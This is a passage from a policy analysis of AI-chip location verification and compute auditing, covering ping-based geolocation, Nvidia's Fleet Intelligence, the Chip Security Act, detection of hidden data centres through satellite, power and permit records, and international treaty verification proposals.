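That is an error rate of about 0.6% for the probes' registered positions, not for judgements about chips. It shows that a public network of landmarks will contain mistakes, and that one mistake is harmless when there are many landmarks. To measure the method's reliability for enforcement, somebody would have to place chips at known sites, secretly move some, and count the false alarms and missed moves.

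Too many false alarms could make the system impractical. If it pinged 100,000 chips once a day and 0.1% of those in their declared locations failed, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, far too many for BIS's dozen or so officers abroad to investigate. Repeating a failed ping an hour later would prevent most false alarms caused by brief network faults, so the rule for repeating pings would matter as much as the accuracy of a single test.

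### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia has built a commercial product that could do some of this, which Reuters first reported in December 2025. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it, and for that reason Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to be much use against smuggling.

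The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia (2026) describes it as a monitoring service for data centres. The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends data on power use, temperature, faults and performance to Nvidia's cloud service. The service also provides an inventory and checks the integrity of the chips' built-in software. Nvidia has published the program's source code so outsiders can inspect it.

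In November 2026 Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would now have to enrol in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to its chips. Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status. At the time, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

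On 30 November Nvidia announced that it will now require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that this will let Nvidia verify the hardware's identity and location during BIS inspections, and that the company will also make physical checks after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for customers that refuse. It also has not given a starting date or said exactly how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

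Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if all of them were B200s, they would equal about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or just over 1% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. TecnoAndroid reports that the software runs on Hopper chips such as the H100 but provides cryptographic attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Many of the chips in documented smuggling cases are Hoppers or older A100s.

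An auditor should also ask how an operator chose which servers to enrol. If the invented operator installed the program only on its declared servers, the dashboard would show 9,900 healthy accelerators in the right place. This would be good evidence that those chips exist, but it would reveal nothing about the other 1,300. The new requirement would close that gap only if Nvidia compared the enrolled chips with its partners' sales records, customer by customer.

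### What the system would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the same report, allow up to $1 million for developing the chips' software and another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The yearly figure matches Transformer's estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. The yearly cost could fall if existing cloud servers are used as landmarks, as they were in the H100 demonstration.

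The higher estimate is safer for planning a worldwide network and is still only about 5% of BIS's 2026 budget. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen call the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Following up on alarms would probably cost much more than sending pings, because each unexplained failure to respond could require an inspector to travel abroad.

### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

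The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but its prospects had improved greatly. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it to the annual defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had yet to vote on this one. According to people familiar with the negotiations, the Act had changed little.

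The Act may not lead to universal pinging. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists several acceptable mechanisms, including periodic audits at the customer's site, certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their chips, and ping-based verification. The committee's March version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), keeps this flexibility. The Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms count. If it accepted periodic audits from everyone, the law would add little to the inspections that BIS and exporters can already arrange. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a customer could prepare for them.

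Under the March version, Commerce would have one year after enactment to require a mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill. If the President signs the defence bill in December 2026, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. Companies would also have to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to rule out that a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, or when there is evidence of tampering. Commerce would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so that requirement could come as late as 2030.

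The March wording covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. An older chip would therefore come under the rule if its owner lawfully resold it abroad, but not if it stayed with its first foreign owner. The same version allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user. That registry might be more useful to an auditor than the pings, because the chips' holder would not have written it.

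### Objections and replies

The chip industry first objected that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview, notes that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Within three weeks the company had announced its requirement for foreign neoclouds, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. The method is still untested against determined cheats.

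In August 2025, Nvidia publicly objected on security grounds, arguing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Supporters reply that a ping needs neither. The Center for AI Safety's campaign page for the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause under which the Act may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that limits where a chip works.

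The clause is a good answer to the charge that this bill requires kill switches, but it is less reassuring about later legislation. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. A foreign buyer might reasonably see that as close to a kill switch.

China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies that they could. After Reuters reported the hidden trackers in 2025, China's state news agency Xinhua published an article portraying the United States as a surveillance empire, according to Garattoni. Bloomberg reported at the time that the Chinese government was discouraging companies from using Nvidia's H20, especially in government systems. Some of this is politically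 useful to a government that wants to promote domestic chips. But customers elsewhere may share the concern, and Transformer reports the argument that tracking could drive them towards Huawei.

Confidentiality is easier to protect with a ping than with fleet software. A landmark server needs only a signed number and a time, which reveal a chip's approximate location but nothing about the data it processes. Fleet Intelligence also records how heavily each chip is used, which a cloud company may not want its supplier to see. A regulator that wanted only location could ask for a program that sends nothing else.

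Industry groups also called the requirements burdensome in a 2025 letter to Congress. The Center for AI Safety says companies could use on-site audits instead, which would suit data centres with no outside connection. Customers whose chips are already online could answer a ping with almost no effort. The main burden would be explaining failed checks, and it would fall most heavily on honest companies with old equipment or unreliable networks.

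An auditor needs location data to check whether 5,000 licensed chips are still in Malaysia, but that data does not show who benefits from the chips. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A ping cannot distinguish these cases, so critics argue that location is the wrong thing to measure. Their objection applies to using location as a test of who benefits from a chip, and BIS now has a separate rule on remote access for that purpose.

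## Searching for undeclared sites

An operator that hides a building can also keep its chips out of any location check, so the auditor has to search for the building itself.

### What nuclear inspectors learned from Iraq

Before 1991 the IAEA checked nuclear material at the facilities Iraq had declared. Its inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, while Iraqi scientists carried out undeclared enrichment research in other buildings on the same site. Baker names Iran, Libya and Syria as other states that built secret nuclear facilities which these checks did not detect. The checks also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea.

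Experts usually give two reasons for the gap, though Baker notes that they cite little evidence. The negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants, and they thought that producing nuclear fuel without outside help would be too difficult for most states. Negotiators of a chip treaty could make a similar mistake by assuming that no new country will learn to make advanced chips.

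After Iraq, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which more than half of the states concerned have since adopted. States that adopt it must report more of their nuclear-related activities, such as manufacturing centrifuges. Inspectors can visit the reported sites at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, take environmental samples anywhere in the country. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under the Protocol, although it denies wanting a weapon. Samples from three suspected sites in Iran contained processed uranium that it struggled to explain.

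Baker found that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable for finding undeclared nuclear sites, because the IAEA has no comprehensive search process of its own. For 2021, the IAEA reported that it was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. The main US–Soviet missile treaties worked similarly. Inspectors visited declared bases, and each government used satellites and presumably spies to look for secret ones.

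Nuclear tests are easier to detect because an explosion sends out waves that distant sensors can pick up. An international network designed to have 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known tests. AI chips give off no such signal, look like any other computers from a distance, and leave no residue comparable to uranium dust. The invented operator's 1,300 hidden accelerators would fit in 163 servers, which a crew could probably load onto a few lorries within 24 hours. An inspector who arrived the next day would find an empty room, though its unusually large power supply would be suspicious.

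A state that wants a nuclear weapon has to build or obtain specialised plants, whereas someone who already has chips needs only power, cooling and a building. The chip inspector's main advantage over a nuclear inspector is access to production records, if the chip factories cooperate. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart.

### How much power hidden chips need

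A running data centre is hardest to hide from its electricity supplier. A rule of thumb for its power draw is 1.5 kilowatts per H100-class chip, including cooling. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, or 1.25 per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the size of data centres, adds 14% for other computing equipment, bringing the figure to 1.4 kilowatts. It then multiplies by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and the rest of the building at peak load, which gives 1.7 to 2.0 kilowatts. The rule of thumb is therefore about right for the computing equipment but too low for a whole building at its peak.

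| H100-class chips | At 1.5 kilowatts each | Whole building at peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 (the hidden units in the example) | 2 megawatts | 2.2–2.6 megawatts |
| 5,000 | 7.5 megawatts | 8.5–10 megawatts |
| 50,000 | 75 megawatts | 85–100 megawatts |

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, counting only the servers, which is similar to 5,500 American homes. They think this is probably too little to reveal a secret site, partly because about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity by 2024. They are more hopeful about finding sites with over 50,000 chips. The operator's hidden site, at 2 megawatts, is far smaller.

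Small sites will become even harder to find as new chips use less power for the same work. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a building that needs 2 megawatts today could do the same work with about 0.8 megawatts in two years.

### What satellites can show

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Analysts need commercial images with pixels covering 30 centimetres or less to count the fans. Thermal images from drones can help show when a building starts running, but not what kind of computer produces the heat.

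The best clue to what kind of computers a building holds is how much cooling it has for its size, because AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry-average power in the same space. But a cryptocurrency mine can have a similar density of fans, and Amazon's standard data centres can house tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

Analysts can also misidentify equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

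Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power in operation on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%. This share cannot be used as a detection rate for hidden sites, because most of the database's leads come from company announcements, news reports and other databases, and an owner hiding a site would not announce it. A New York Times report, for instance, led Epoch's researchers to Madison County, Mississippi, where they recognised Amazon's buildings by their resemblance to those at a site in Indiana.

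Epoch AI also warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha have a combined capacity of about 210 megawatts, or 30 megawatts each. The operator's 2-megawatt site would need a fifteenth of the capacity of one such tower, roughly as much cooling as a large office block. Satellite images can therefore help find sites with tens of thousands of chips, but an auditor looking for 1,300 chips needs to know the site's address first.

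### Permits, electricity bills and network links

Paper records can reveal sites that are hard to spot in overhead images. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner.

Documents filed with local agencies can show how many chips a company has when images can't. Globaia's *datacenter buildout* lists 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 A100s that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had in part of a shared building in Atlanta. The cooling equipment serves other tenants too, so nobody could work out xAI's share from an image. Business Insider reported the chip numbers from documents submitted to a local development agency. An auditor could ask for similar documents wherever companies apply for tax breaks, but an operator that wants secrecy can choose not to apply.

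Electricity companies can identify customers with a large, steady load, though a bank's data centre also runs day and night. Consumption can also understate the number of chips, because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. ABC Color (2026) reports an estimate by the Chinese technology company Tencent that graphics processors in China's computing centres are in use less than 30% of the time on average. The size of the grid connection can overstate the number of chips, because an operator may have ordered power for racks that are still empty.

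A government could also generate the power itself, which would keep it out of electricity companies' records. Scher and Thiergart point out that an American naval reactor produces tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and they think a state could covertly supply hundreds of megawatts for a forbidden training run.

Network records are weaker evidence, because video-streaming services also need fast links and encryption hides what the traffic contains. A secret cluster that trains a model on its own needs very little outside traffic. Several sites training one model together have to exchange data, so heavy traffic between them could be a useful lead. However, newer training methods exchange data less often.

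These records are much more useful once an auditor knows roughly what is missing. In the invented example, suppliers' records show 800 accelerators that the operator hasn't declared. The auditor could ask local electricity companies which customers obtained connections of 1 to 3 megawatts after the deliveries, then check whether any of them are the operator's subsidiaries, landlords or contractors.

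If this led to the second site, its electricity meter would help reveal the last 500 units as well. With all the chips busy, the meter would show about 2 megawatts. Accelerators draw 1.5 to 2.0 kilowatts each, so that is enough power for 1,000 to 1,300 of them, more than the 800 in suppliers' records. An inspector would still have to count the chips, because other equipment might be using the extra power.

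### Measuring Huawei's Horinger site from outside

Epoch AI's study of a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how accurately outsiders can measure a large site they already know about. Huawei had announced the campus, so the researchers did not have to search for it.

Huawei's Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) excluded the north zone because its buildings had few cooling towers, which suggested ordinary computing. An analyst who measured only floor space would have counted them. Other organisations also have many data centres in the wider area. ABC Color reports 62 projects at various stages, including complexes belonging to Bank of China, the Agricultural Bank and China Mobile.

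The estimate then goes from cooling to power and from power to chips:

1. Four buildings in the west and south zones had dense cooling. From the type, size and number of the cooling units, the researchers calculated that the buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
2. Three of the four appeared to be running. The evidence included water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which form when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture.
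3. The researchers assumed that about 76% of the racks were full, the reported average for the area, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That reduced the three buildings' capacity to 170 megawatts.
4. They inferred the chip models from Huawei's sales over time, assuming that chips start running four months after their sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip.
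5. A 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100. The total was 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

Epoch AI compared its figure of 286 megawatts with the capacity of the substation, 304 megawatts, and of the backup generators, 230 megawatts, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The three figures are similar, but they don't measure quite the same thing. If the substation also has to supply the cooling, only about 220 to 250 of its 304 megawatts would be left for the computers, which would still be enough for the racks Epoch AI thinks are full.

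A local government figure provides another check on Epoch AI's estimate. ABC Color reports that official documents give the whole Horinger area 146,000 petaflops of AI computing, or 146 million trillion operations per second. If the figure counts 8-bit operations, the whole area has only about 74,000 H100e, which is less than Epoch AI's central estimate for Huawei alone. If it counts 16-bit operations, the area has about 148,000 H100e, and Huawei has a little over half of them by that estimate. The 16-bit reading fits better, though the 8-bit total is still within Epoch AI's interval.

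The images do not show who made the chips, which is a serious limitation for anyone investigating smuggling. Xataka reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's. If the same three buildings held those Nvidia chips, they would have roughly 200,000 H100e and look the same from above. Huawei has a clear reason to use its own chips, but an auditor looking at a cloud company's site would not have that clue.

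The range is also too wide to expose most false declarations. If Huawei had declared 50,000 H100e at Horinger but held 81,000, the declaration would have been well within the interval. The power estimate is more precise. Epoch AI says its estimates of computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about what hardware is in the racks, which an inspector could determine in a visit.

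### Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

People who work at a hidden site know about it, however little electricity it uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among its six main forms of verification, with satellite images as a less robust supplement. The three personnel-based methods need little new technology, but according to the paper, it is unclear how effective each is.

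The chance that a whistleblower exposes a site depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of reporting the site in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 18% if 20 people know about it and 87% if 200 do. Small sites are therefore harder to detect this way too. The calculation assumes that insiders decide independently, but a government would choose loyal staff and could threaten their families.

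To protect whistleblowers, an international body would need a confidential channel that the employer and host government cannot monitor, and it might have to offer them a safe place to live. Baker and colleagues recommend keeping whistleblower programmes private and narrow in scope, so that an employee can report a treaty violation without publishing the company's technical secrets.

A technician may not know whether a site has been declared, or may mistake ordinary servers for AI servers. A photograph of a few serial numbers is the most useful evidence a whistleblower can provide. The auditor can look up the numbers in suppliers' records, as Gigabyte did for the rack in Shanghai, without revealing who took the picture.

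Interviews are more useful when inspectors question people separately about routine matters. An inspector can ask a warehouse manager, an electrician and a network engineer how many racks arrived in March and where they went. Any false story the employer has prepared must be consistent in all these details. Innocent people also misremember dates, so inspectors should respond to a contradiction by checking the delivery notes rather than accusing anyone. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie-detection technology might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

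Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and break into computer networks without the target country's consent. But other governments may find the agencies' claims hard to verify, since the agencies conceal their sources and serve one side. This is why the IAEA still sends inspectors to places that an intelligence agency believes it has already identified. A chip inspectorate would need a similar right to visit undeclared buildings, preferably at much less than 24 hours' notice.

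### When small sites matter

Splitting chips between small sites makes nearly every search method less effective, because each building has a modest electricity bill and no unusual cooling, and only a few people need to know about it. The 1,300 hidden accelerators could occupy ten buildings that each draw about 200 kilowatts.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. In a national total, 1,300 chips are trivial, since China alone probably held about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. They would matter to an exporter who promised to keep them out of China. The strictest case is a treaty that limits AI training, because even a modest number of chips can exceed a low limit if they run long enough.

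The draft treaty in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. The time a group of chips needs to reach that limit is

time = 10^24 ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved)

An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. If the chips achieve half of that, the times are:

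| H100s working together | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years |
| 1,300 | 9 days |
| 5,000 | 2.3 days |
| 50,000 | 6 hours |

The operator's hidden chips could therefore break the limit in nine days if they were in one place. Spread over ten buildings, they would take longer because the sites have to exchange data while they train. Scher and Thiergart expect a determined government to accept this penalty. They argue that even if splitting 100,000 H100s between 20 sites raised the cost by 30%, a state could easily afford it.

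The number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability also falls as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing required falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s would need about 1,100 two years later. A treaty that exempts small sites would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would bring many more ordinary businesses under inspection.

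### Three proposals for international verification

Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors look for a random sample of the chips that a country reports at each site. This tests only whether the reported chips exist, so they would also use national intelligence to search for unreported buildings.

Baker and colleagues separate checking declared computing from making sure there is no undeclared computing. Three of their six verification layers are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are the personnel-based methods. The researchers believe each complete layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, which would make the system hard to cheat. This seems optimistic for hidden sites, because a sensor on one server cannot reveal another that nobody has found.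 The technical layers also need substantial research before they could withstand a determined government.

The proposal covers the use of thousands of chips for several months. This protects small businesses from intrusive checks, but the hypothetical operator's second site would probably be too small to be covered.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. Countries would gather their chips into monitored sites, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100 equivalents together anywhere else. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. The low limit would make violations easy to prove, since finding a third full server in an unmonitored room would be enough evidence. But inspectors would also have a huge number of places to check. A cheat could still spread 1,300 chips over 82 rooms without exceeding the limit in any room, although using them together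 for a prohibited training run would still be illegal.

| Proposal | Role of the first declaration | Chips sold before the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Starting point for sampling and inspection | Find them through self-reports, intelligence and whistleblowers |
| Baker and colleagues | Covers known computing, with a separate check for hidden sites | Add external monitoring devices, or replace insecure chips |
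| Draft agreement | One source among many | Locate them and bring them into monitored sites |

None of the three proposals assumes that the first declaration is honest. A false declaration would do the most damage to Scher and Thiergart's scheme, because the inspectors' sample is drawn from the declaration. It would do the least damage to the draft agreement, provided that the police and intelligence agencies searching for chips did their work well, which is doubtful when they belong to the government under suspicion.

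Older chips are the hardest part of all three schemes because no central register covers them. Attaching a monitoring device to an old chip requires physical access, so somebody has to find the chip first. The draft agreement gives a good argument against waiting until newer chips outnumber the older ones, which is that the danger depends on how many chips remain unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. If inspectors accounted for 95% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, the missing million would still have nearly as much computing power as Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

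The draft agreement also rejects voluntary registration, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. The paper proposing it acknowledges that neither government is currently willing to sign, and suggests starting with smaller transparency measures, as many arms-control agreements did. The IAEA, for example, inspected some nuclear exports before it inspected whole countries. A chip inspectorate could likewise begin with exported chips, for which suppliers' records already exist.

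### Computing rented from abroad

A list of the chips OpenAI owns would leave out most of the computing it uses, and an audit of a whole country's chips can have the same problem. If a Chinese company rents 10,000 accelerators in Malaysia, even a perfect search of every building in China would find none of them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese organisations rent about a million H100e abroad, and an audit of China's chips would miss these even if everyone declared honestly.

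The hypothetical operator could sell its 1,300 hidden accelerators, rent the same number from a foreign cloud company and correctly declare the 9,900 it still owns. The audit would then find no hidden accelerators, although the operator would still have as much computing power as before.

Until BIS's November 2026 rule, US export controls set no limit on how much cloud computing Chinese customers could rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that if providers track the amount, they do not publish it and apparently do not give it to the US government. ChinaTalk argues that Washington needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, like banks' identity checks, to learn how Chinese companies use this computing and get around existing rules.

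Useful provider records would name each customer and its ultimate owner, and give the chip model, the number of chip-hours and the dates. An auditor could then convert the rental into an average number of H100e:

average H100e rented = chip-hours × speed relative to an H100 ÷ hours in the period

A customer that rents 8.76 million B200-hours in a year has rented the equivalent of 1,000 B200s running continuously, or about 2,500 H100e. The auditor should report this rented capacity separately from the compute stock. Adding it to the customer's own chips would show how much computing the customer could use, but adding up every country's rented and owned chips would count the rented ones twice.

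Provider records can be false or incomplete for the same reasons as purchase records. A shell company can rent chips for somebody else, and a customer can sublet computing to a third company unknown to the provider. A customer could also rent modest amounts from many providers to keep each contract below the threshold for reporting or licensing. To detect this, a regulator would have to collect the records in one place and match customers by their owners, payment details and contacts rather than by name alone, since a company could sign each contract through a different subsidiary.
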